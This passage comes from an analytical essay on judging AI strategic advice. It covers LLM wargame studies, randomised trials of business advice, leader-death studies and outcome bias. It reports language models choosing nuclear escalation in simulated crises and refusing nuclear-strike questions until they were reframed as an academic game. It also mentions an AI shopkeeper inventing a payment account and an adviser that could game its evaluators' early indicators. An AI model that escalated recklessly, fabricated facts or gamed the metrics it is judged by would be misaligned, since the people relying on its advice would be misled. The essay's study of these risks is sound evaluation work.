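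This is rare evidence about AI advice rather than AI play, but a dozen games is a small sample, and players in the same game can gain only at one another's expense. The researchers also found that receiving advice could help players who did not follow it. Perhaps the suggestions made them look at the board again or consider what an opponent might do. A company that did better after it started using an AI adviser might have benefited in the same way. To find out how much the quality of the advice matters, an evaluator would need a comparison group that receives advice from a mediocre program without knowing it is mediocre.

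### Language models in open-ended crises

Most crises have no agreed list of moves, so before language models, computers could handle crisis games only by simplifying them. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites Brewer and Blair's 1979 warning that computer simulations might mislead policymakers because they could not capture the complexity of crises. It also cites Emery's 2021 finding that computer assistance made wargames more rational but led to more use of nuclear weapons.

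*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large wargame experiments with language models. In each run, eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Another language model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

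None of the models significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days, and sudden escalations were hard to predict. Among models with the usual safety training, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally used nuclear weapons, in at most about 0.2% of actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without that training used them in about 7% of its actions. All these models are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but later experiments were modeled on this one.

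In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used much newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each game put two models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Every pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

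At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table includes wins only from games between different models.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
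| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated the lesser nuclear action it had chosen. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one. Threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

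League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results from their own game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but did not get them. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals, and they made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and Red and Blue fought a nuclear war.

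League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. If that means three, it is enough to show that Payne's 95% rate of nuclear use does not apply to their game, because at that rate three games in a row without nuclear use would happen about once in 8,000 tries. It is far too few to show that nuclear use is rare, since a true rate of 63% would still produce three games without it 5% of the time. They also can't tell what caused the difference from Payne's results, because their players both began without assigned goals and could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu.

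### What the design does to a score

League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends more on the objectives a game gives its players than on the models' dispositions. Some of Payne's evidence fits this. In one of his scenarios, the instructions for the leader of a rising power included a warning that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. A rival explanation is that models escalate because the books and articles they learn from cover deterrence and nuclear strategy much more than how crises end peacefully. League and Dawson attribute this view to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, and Rivera and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024. Both explanations could be partly right.

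A more basic problem with using Payne's results to rank advisers is that the ranking depends on how many games have deadlines. Claude won two thirds of its games against other models overall, and GPT-5.2 won half. Claude won all its games without deadlines and a third of those with them, whereas GPT-5.2 won none without and three quarters with. If these rates hold and d is the share of games with a deadline, Claude would win 1 − 2d/3 of its games and GPT-5.2 would win 3d/4. Claude would therefore rank higher in any tournament where d is below about 0.71, and GPT-5.2 in any where it is above, but nobody knows what share of real crises have deadlines of this kind.

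The reversal is uncertain. For each of the two models, a gap that large between games with and without deadlines would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The two results are also not independent, because three of the games without deadlines were between Claude and GPT-5.2. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so some other feature of those scenarios may have mattered.

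How models compare also depends on the formula for the score. Rivera and colleagues gave each action points for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added them up. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-4's average score was 9.78 and Llama 2's was 4.44. But GPT-4 took no violent actions in that scenario, while Llama 2 averaged six violent actions and 0.4 nuclear ones per run. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, including many that were hostile but non-violent. A minister who feared nuclear war most would prefer GPT-4 despite its higher score.

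The wording of a question can affect a model's answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which models made different decisions after a researcher reworded the description of a crisis or ran it again. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), each model reads the same nine rounds of a crisis and chooses an action for the tenth, and only the language of the text varies. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine models answered once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, so an evaluator may be measuring how models play games rather than how they would advise a president.

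An adviser should recommend different things to a client who wants peace on almost any terms and a client who insists on winning. Red's change of behaviour in League and Dawson's third version is therefore not necessarily a fault, though it would be if Red had misjudged what nuclear weapons would achieve. Translation, however, does not change the crisis, so a model that gives different advice in Japanese and English must be wrong in at least one of them unless the options are about equally good.

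A score therefore depends on the scenario, goals, list of moves, scoring formula and wording, as well as the model. Repeating the same game, like repeating a business simulation, reduces the effect of chance but doesn't show how the score would change in a different game. Payne also counted whichever side came out ahead in the simulation as the winner, even after a nuclear exchange, though a government might regard some of those victories as disasters.

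### Five ways an AI wargame can fail

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody should use a wargame involving language models to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The danger is greatest in open-ended games, because a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin names five failure modes, and earlier experiments show how most of them could arise.

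A staff officer who presented a language model's suggestion as the finding of a wargame would be engaging in *decision laundering*. The suggestion would carry the authority of an exercise, and no one would have to take responsibility for it.

*Adjudication opacity* makes it impossible to trace why a move had a given effect. A critic can find the line in a casualty table that she thinks is wrong. If a language model is used to decide whether a blockade succeeds, it can generate a plausible explanation afterwards, but that explanation may not reflect how the model produced the result.

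*Role collapse* is a risk whenever a model plays several people. If an American president, a Chinese general and the umpire all reason the same way, the game contains only one point of view. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents' characters.

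Escalation that comes from a wargame's adjudicator or rules could make peaceful players look warlike. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of the players' actions in every run, and it was also among the most aggressive models as a player. If its descriptions made the world sound more dangerous, they may have raised the other models' scores. The researchers did not expect their choice of adjudicator to have much effect. Such escalation is easier to trace in Payne's games, because a rule about accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars.

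A *failure of strategic imagination* is the hardest to detect. If the models consider only familiar options, the game will not include the move that would have surprised everyone, and running it a thousand more times may not produce that move either. This matters a great deal for a claim of superhuman strategy, because part of a strategist's value is thinking of options that others have missed.

Matlin concludes that open-ended wargames are useful today as stress tests of AI agents that might influence decisions. A stress test can expose a fault but can't justify relying on a system. If an adviser recommends a disastrous attack in one game, we know it can do so, but even a hundred good games don't show what it would do in the next crisis. An apparent fault still needs checking, because it may come from the game rather than the adviser. League and Dawson's models would have seemed dangerously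 aggressive to someone who saw only the third version of their game, though the first two versions were reassuring.

The proposed standard is also stricter than the one armed forces apply to people. The US Navy based its Pacific campaign partly on unvalidated games judged by human umpires with their own opinions. One reason to demand more of AI is that many institutions may use the same few models and would then make the same mistakes.

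### The case for larger series of games

League and Dawson draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same weaknesses. They want researchers to run wargames as experiments, changing one feature at a time and repeating each version often enough to measure the effect of chance. Most wargames described as analytical don't do this. Human players are expensive, and they differ in background and mood, so no organisation could afford all the games needed to separate these influences. AI players could make these experiments affordable if researchers first calibrate the players and the games.

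A series of games could settle disagreements such as the one with Payne's results. An experiment could combine two kinds of goal (assigned or chosen by the players) with two kinds of move (from a menu or free), making four versions of one crisis. With 30 games of each version, or 120 in total, a difference of about 26 percentage points in nuclear use between any two versions would be twice its standard error. That is precise enough to explain a gap between 95% and nearly zero. Adding deadlines would double the number of versions to eight, and adding languages or different adjudicators would multiply it again, but computers can run the games unattended.

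Others doubt that AI players are worth calibrating. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls it a category error to treat games between AI models as wargames, whose purpose is to study how humans think under strategic conditions. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that professional wargamers care more about how players reach decisions than about who wins. She points out that human players hold grudges, forget things and want to survive, and that a language model does none of these the way a human does.

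These objections are strong if the aim is to learn how a human government would behave, but they matter less if it is to learn how an AI adviser behaves, since the adviser is then the subject of the experiment. But the adviser's success depends on its opponents. A recommendation that works against three language models might fail against a frightened human leader, so some games would need human opponents, which would raise the cost again.

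A large series of games would also leave the adjudicator's errors in place. If a language model decides what each move causes, 10,000 games will measure precisely which strategies its rulings favor. Using several independent adjudicators, including some human experts, would at least show how much the ranking of advisers depends on the adjudicator. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) makes a related proposal that designers of AI-graded tests adopt the adjudication practices of traditional wargaming.

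### Testing officers with wargames

Armed forces now use simulated conflict to judge people as well as plans. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation that includes wargames. It is for army, air force and marine colonels and navy captains who seek promotion to the lowest rank of general or admiral (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*).

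The announcement is too recent for anyone to have compared candidates' scores with their later performance as generals. The comparison will be difficult because the Pentagon will never see how the officers it rejects would have performed. Suppose the true correlation between scores and later success is 0.37, the average for civilian assessment centres. If only the top-scoring third of candidates are promoted, their scores will be fairly similar, and the correlation among promoted officers will fall to about 0.21. Detecting it reliably would take about 180 promoted officers instead of 55. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by testing one group of candidates and withholding their scores from the promotion board.

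Measuring success is harder still. Few generals command in a major war, and luck affects the battle records of those who do. A validation study would probably have to rely on superiors' ratings, and a superior who knows an officer's test score may let it influence the rating. One check that would take months instead of years is to have each officer play two different games with different umpires. If an officer's two scores barely agreed, neither could be a good measure of her strategic ability.

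The US Marine Corps is also arranging a contest between people and AI. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play online wargames involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Strategy Robot is supplying the AI opponent. The company was founded by Tuomas Sandholm, whose group at Carnegie Mellon built the poker program Libratus. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so final results are not due until spring.

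The tournament uses Command Professional Edition, a commercial simulation that calculates the outcome of each engagement. This removes the umpire's discretion, but a decisive AI victory would still depend on the program's assumptions about missiles, sensors and drones. As in a business simulation, the AI could also win by exploiting a flaw in the rules. The human players are volunteers, and a language model will review each finished game and discuss their mistakes with them. The organisers will be able to measure any improvement over the four months, but they will need a group without the review tool to learn whether the model's advice caused it.

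## Field evidence on advice, leaders and AI-run businesses

Researchers can test whether advice helps real organisations by giving it to some, chosen at random, and withholding it from others. They can then use the results of the organisations without advice to estimate how the advised ones would have done without it.

Each firm in such a trial still shows only one of its two potential outcomes. But a coin flip decides which firms get advice, so well-run firms are no more likely to get it, and in large groups the average results should differ only because of the advice. The gap between the averages therefore estimates the average of Y(advised) − Y(unadvised). If advice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a trial would need about 300 firms in each group to detect the gain by the standard of proof used earlier for track records.

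The estimate will be wrong if advice to one firm affects the others. If advised shops gain $10 a week by taking customers from unadvised shops, which lose $10, the trial will show a benefit of $20 although total sales have not changed. One remedy is to randomise whole markets. VoxDev's *Training Entrepreneurs* (2025), a review of trials with small and large firms, describes a Kenyan trial that used this method to test business training for women. Total sales grew in the markets with training, so the trained women had not simply taken sales from their neighbours.

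### Consultants and start-up courses

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known trial of management consulting, which involved 17 large textile firms around Mumbai with 28 plants between them. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every firm. At 11 firms chosen at random, they then spent four more months introducing 38 practices, such as recording defects daily and keeping the factory floor tidy. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year.

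J-PAL's summary *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that quality defects fell by about half and annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. VoxDev gives the same sum per firm. The researchers calculated the profit increase from changes in quality, stock and output. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 per firm at market prices.

Seventeen firms is a tiny sample, but random assignment lets an evaluator judge the role of luck. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 firms out of 17. If the consulting had no effect, each firm would have had the same results in either group, so the evaluator can recalculate the gap for every possible choice and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. This test requires only that the choice was random, unlike the tests of long-lived successful firms, which needed a model of how luck works.

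The Mumbai trial tested the effect of helping firms carry out advice more than the effect of the advice itself, because the six comparison firms also received a diagnosis and recommendations. The 38 practices were already standard in American, European and Japanese factories, so the consultants were passing on known methods rather than choosing between uncertain strategies.

The researchers returned nine years later and found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often after a key manager left (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). The treated plants still used more of the practices than the comparison plants, by 19.7 percentage points according to one researcher's account for the World Bank.

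A firm that hires consultants outside a trial has no comparison group. VoxDev warns that such a firm may be unable to tell whether the advice helped, since profits are volatile and effects are often hard to detect even in trials with hundreds of firms. A client's satisfaction or dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence of whether the advice was good. For example, tailors in Ghana who followed consultants' recommendations earned less in the short term and went back to their old methods, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had persisted.

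Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, studied choices closer to strategic decisions, such as whether to abandon a business idea or change its customers. They combined four trials in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms. The treatment and control groups took courses of the same length from the same instructors and learned the same techniques, including surveys and experiments. Entrepreneurs in the treatment group also learned to state a theory of why their business should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them. One entrepreneur who sold electronics suspected that customers wanted solutions and did not care about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than those he advertised as products.

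Over the following months (up to 16 in the Italian trials and nine in London), entrepreneurs in the treatment group were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their idea. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change of direction and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The researchers regard the extra closures as a benefit because they save entrepreneurs from wasting money on bad projects. The trials measure how the course affected these decisions, but not whether the decisions were wise, because no one can observe whether the closed firms would have failed.

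Revenue offers a partial check, because the averages include the firms that closed. The treatment group earned about €7,000 more per firm (p = 0.030), but this result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Revenues had a standard deviation of about €83,000, so a plain comparison of the two groups has a standard error of about €6,000. The reported p-value is lower than that comparison would give, and it depends on how the analysis groups firms by instructor. One firm earned €1,489,026, which alone raised its group's average by about €3,900.

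### An AI adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI advice with 640 small business owners in Kenya, which ran from May to November 2023. Half the owners could message a version of GPT-4 on WhatsApp that the researchers had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*). The other half received a standard business guide.

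In the published version, the researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow.

If the two groups were equal in size and earnings, a loss of 10% and a gain of 15% would average to a gain of 2.5%. Profits vary so much among small businesses that a trial of this size could not detect such a gain. If the standard deviation of profits were as large as the average profit, detecting it would take about 20,000 firms in each group, or somewhat fewer with an adjustment for each firm's earlier profits.

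The average effect of advice therefore depends on both the adviser and the client. The same GPT-4 adviser could have passed a trial among successful owners and failed one among struggling owners. The design of the tool may matter too. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Camuffo and others in which the design of an AI system determined whether people evaluated its suggestions critically or just accepted them. In Csaszar and colleagues' own Kickstarter contest, teams that combined people with AI did no better than the best model alone. An organisation that wants good strategic advice from AI might have to change how it chooses among the AI's suggestions.

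A trial of human training had a similar result. VoxDev reports that researchers randomly gave 305 Colombian start-ups either managerial training, on running a firm efficiently, or entrepreneurial training, on new products and changes of direction. The average firm's sales grew more with managerial training, but the very best firms seemed to benefit from entrepreneurial training. Bold strategic advice may help only firms that can already act on it.

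### Larger trials involving AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading AI models and technical training. The treatment group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The comparison group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship instead. Treated firms found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group, mainly in product development and strategy. They were also 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

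The trial tested advice about AI, given through case studies, rather than advice from AI. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical firm gained. For example, suppose nine firms in ten have revenue of $100,000 with or without the case studies, and the rest have $1 million without them and $2.7 million with them. Average revenue then rises by a factor of 1.9, although most firms gain nothing.

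The largest trial by far took place on a Chinese shopping website in 2019 and 2020. In *Lifting Growth Barriers for New Firms*, Jin and Sun (2021) report that a training programme reached more than two million new sellers, and that those with access earned more and attracted more customers. According to Marsheck's *AI for social good*, which appears to describe the same programme, an AI tool chose each seller's training materials using data on the shop's performance. With so many firms, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. However, the training covered practical skills for running an online shop, and sellers could undo most of the resulting decisions within days.

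Two trials should provide more direct evidence. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, a trial registered in the AEA RCT Registry in May 2026, will measure sales, profits, employment and management quality. In Tanzania, researchers working with IPA, a non-profit that runs trials in poor countries, are testing voice-based training and an AI chatbot with 1,200 business owners.

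None of these trials can show that AI is a better strategist than people, because none compares an AI adviser with the best available human advisers. The comparison group in the Kenyan trial had a written guide. To test for superhuman strategy, a trial would have to give every client recommendations from both the AI and the best human advisers, or from one of the two chosen at random.

The first design, in which researchers collect both recommendations in every case and randomise which one the client follows only when they differ, is more efficient. Suppose the AI system and the human experts disagree in one case out of five, and the first design needs 100 disagreements. Researchers would have to collect recommendations in about 500 cases to find them. If they instead assigned each client one adviser, the four cases in five where the advice is the same would dilute the average difference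 to a fifth of its size. The trial would then need 25 times 100, or 2,500, clients, which is five times as many cases as the first design.

### Leaders removed by chance

Leaders are not assigned to countries at random, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader is misleading. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. A change in growth under a new leader may therefore be due to the conditions that led to the old leader's removal.

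Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. A heart attack may end a leader's rule in a boom or a slump, so its timing should be unrelated to the economy. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* reports that they identified 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. They found that growth shifted around these deaths more than it would by chance, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

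These shifts went in both directions. If growth rises after some deaths and falls after others, leaders probably matter, but the test does not show which of them were good. *Leader Value Added* tries to estimate individual leaders' contributions, and notes that fast growth is part of the usual justification for the rule of Deng Xiaoping in China, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Paul Kagame in Rwanda. But a leader's effect on growth is hard to measure. If annual growth has a standard deviation of four percentage points for reasons unrelated to the leader, the difference between two leaders' ten-year averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a leader who raised growth by two points would be hard to distinguish from one who had no effect.

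Assassination attempts offer a closer comparison, because failed attempts show what happens when the leader survives. In November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Of the 298 attempts, 59 succeeded, according to Reason's *Kill Joy*. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt.

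Illness provides similar evidence about companies. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events*, used Danish records to study firms while their chief executives were in hospital. Profitability and investment fell, while the illness of other senior managers had no similar effect. This is better evidence than the statistical studies of chief-executive effects, because a product inherited from a predecessor keeps selling while the chief executive is in hospital and so can't explain the fall in profitability.

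These studies compare periods under a particular leader with periods under a successor or during the leader's temporary absence. Like the statistical estimates, they measure the combined effect of everything a leader does. An autocrat may have chosen the right currency but fought a war he should have avoided, and the change in growth after his death would not separate the effects of those two decisions. As evidence about AI advisers, the studies show only that the stakes are high enough for better decisions to matter. An AI system that replaced a chief executive entirely would be easier to compare with her than one that advised her.

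### AI systems that run real businesses

Some companies have let AI systems make the decisions themselves. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money. It sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost, and it gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers.

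This evidence comes from one month in one shop, with no comparison group. A human manager might also have lost money in an office where the staff enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. Even so, some individual mistakes were clear. A customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, and the system did not take up the offer. The result of accepting was almost known, because the customer had already named the price. Small commercial decisions can sometimes be checked this way, but decisions to enter a market or start a war cannot.

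Anthropic later reported better results from a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager to supervise the shopkeeper. It credited part of the improvement to procedures that made the system check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Because these changes came together, we cannot tell from the improvement how much better the newer models were at business. Running the old and new models with the same new tools would have separated the effect of the model from that of the tools.

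In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the 2026 contest whose winner made no sales, the models at least competed during the same week. But the contest lasted only 77 hours, and in that time doing nothing can beat a good plan that begins with an investment.

Live trading produces results faster. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost roughly 31% to 63%, and GPT-5 lost the most.

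The six returns averaged about −28%, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, so the winner, Qwen, finished about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The best of six random draws from a normal distribution is typically about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so Qwen's result is roughly what one would expect if the models differed only in luck. The models also traded with borrowed money, which magnifies the effect of luck. Two and a half weeks is too short to tell whether they differed in skill.

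Still, researchers can learn from a single run if they keep its records. They can check whether the system followed its own plan, whether it noticed contrary evidence, and whether its forecasts of sales or prices came true. One serious failure shows that the system can fail that way. If an AI shopkeeper invents a payment account, or an AI trader risks its whole balance on one bet, researchers can conclude without a comparison group that it needs supervision. Success is less informative, because a reckless trader can also make money.

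A business with many customers can also test some of its decisions by running trials on those customers. Donati and Sarvary (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, randomised access to AI features among millions of users of one online retailer. The features raised sales by 0 to 16.3%, and the four that worked were together worth about $5 per consumer a year. An AI system running a shop could likewise vary its prices at random to learn which worked best, but the decision to open the shop would still have only one outcome.

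### Decisions too rare for a trial

Trials work when many comparable organisations make decisions whose results appear within a few years. The treatment usually affects dozens of modest decisions per firm, and the trial measures their combined average effect. Fifty good decisions about stock and prices could mask the harm from one bad strategic decision, and that harm might not show up at all in a trial that ended after a year.

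Researchers could in principle run a randomised trial of merger advice, since they would need to randomise only who receives it. If the value that mergers create has a standard deviation of 30% of the purchase price, and better advice adds 3% on average, detecting the improvement would take about 1,240 mergers in each group. Few boards would agree to have their adviser for a billion-dollar purchase chosen at random.

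Wars are rarer still, and no government would accept random advice about starting one. The cases would not be independent either, because what one country does affects its allies and enemies. Even if an AI adviser did well in trials with shops and start-ups, using it in a war would mean assuming that the same ability carries over.

### Early indicators in place of distant results

Evaluators might not have to wait ten years for a result if something they could measure in the first year predicted it. Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate. For example, they may test a drug by its effect on blood pressure because strokes take years to occur. *The Surrogate Index* (Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, 2019) describes how to combine several early measures into a prediction of the long-run result.

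In this method, researchers first use older records to estimate the average long-run result, Y, for organisations with each value of the early indicator, S. They then run a short trial, predict each organisation's Y from its S, and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

Suppose that in older records, start-ups with a paying customer after one year had a 50% chance of surviving for five years, and the others had a 20% chance. In a new trial, advice raises the share with a paying customer from 40% to 60%. Predicted five-year survival then rises from 32% to 38%.

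Most importantly, the advice must affect Y only through S. Formally, among organisations with the same S, Y must be independent of whether they received the advice. Suppose the advisers told start-ups to attract customers with ruinous discounts, so that advised firms with a paying customer had only a 35% chance of survival. True survival in the advised group would be 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 29%. The indicator would show a gain of six percentage points even though the advice had caused a loss of three. The old relationship between S and Y must also hold in the new market.

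The first condition failed in the treatment of heart-attack patients. Doctors once gave these patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those who had them were more likely to die. A trial published in 1991 found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but raised the death rate. In groups of nearly equal size, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on a placebo.

Long follow-ups of business trials show that early results can overstate or understate long-term effects. According to VoxDev, entrepreneurship education at Tunisian universities increased the number of new firms after one year, but there was no effect after four. Training that encouraged small-business owners in Togo to show more initiative raised profits by 30% over the first two and a half years and by 52% after about seven and a half. In Vietnam, factories that received training in production methods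 were 17 percentage points more likely to be in business after five years, but after ten the difference had disappeared.

Using several indicators makes the condition more plausible, since tracking cash reserves would have exposed the ruinous discounts. But strategic decisions often work by accepting bad early results. An evaluator who used first-year profit would have counted Intel's 1986 loss against its decision to leave the memory business. The older records also come from firms that followed ordinary strategies, so they are least useful for judging an adviser who recommends something new. An AI adviser that learned which indicators its evaluators used might improve those while harming the long-run result, even if every indicator had been reliable before.

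## Judging the advice before its results are known

A client usually has to accept or reject strategic advice years before its results appear, and even first-year indicators come too late for that choice. But the client has the adviser's reasoning, and someone can check whether its facts and arithmetic are right, whether it considers the obvious alternatives, and whether the recommendation follows from the stated probabilities and goals. Checking the reasoning early also avoids hindsight bias, which makes it hard for people who know how a decision turned out to judge it fairly.

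### How results mislead judges

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the risk in both versions. The researchers asked eight of the students whether results should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

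In another experiment, 40 people rated choices between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. A roulette wheel settled the gamble, so the decision-maker could not have known anything that the judges did not. On a scale from −30 to 30, judges gave taking the gamble an average rating of 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss. The result of the option not taken also affected ratings. Choosing the certain $200 was rated 15.1 on average when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Even if judges of a strategic decision could see how the alternative would have turned out, luck in that result might also bias their ratings.

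Results are fair evidence about the quality of advice when the judge does not know what the adviser knew. A board that never saw its adviser's reasons can reasonably think less of him after a failure, because he may have overlooked a warning. If the board had his reasons and probabilities in writing beforehand, the failure should change its opinion much less.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Most participants, unlike the original students, thought the result should count, so part of the effect may reflect their idea of a good decision rather than a failure to ignore luck.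 But the 44 who said it should not count still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success.

Outcome bias can distort a rating even when the judge knows the odds, while hindsight bias distorts the judge's estimate of the odds. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked for the probability of each of four outcomes. Some accounts ended with a sentence saying that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had. In one group, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Over 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8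 percentage points. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the increase was still 9.2 points.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. An adviser who happened to mention this in a memo would have looked more perceptive after a British victory than after a defeat.

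Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of 0.12. The other may be an earlier report of the same experiment, since it also examined depressive symptoms and describes its result in nearly the same words. The evidence is therefore stronger for outcome bias than for hindsight bias, but an evaluator can avoid both by having judges grade the advice before the result exists.

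### What expert ratings measure

Grading advice before its results are known keeps luck out of the ratings but leaves the judges' opinions as the standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) examined 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition. Three to five investors had scored each plan on criteria such as its team, finances and market. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score each plan three times on the same criteria and averaged its scores. The model's average correlated with the investors' average at 0.52, while the agreement between individual investors was only 0.25.

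These two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. If two investors' scores correlate at 0.25, one investor's scores should correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others, and the averages of two separate panels of four should correlate at about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore predicted a panel's opinion better than a typical investor would have, and almost as well as a second panel. But the comparison does not include how the start-ups later performed, so it cannot show whether the investors or the model recognised good companies.

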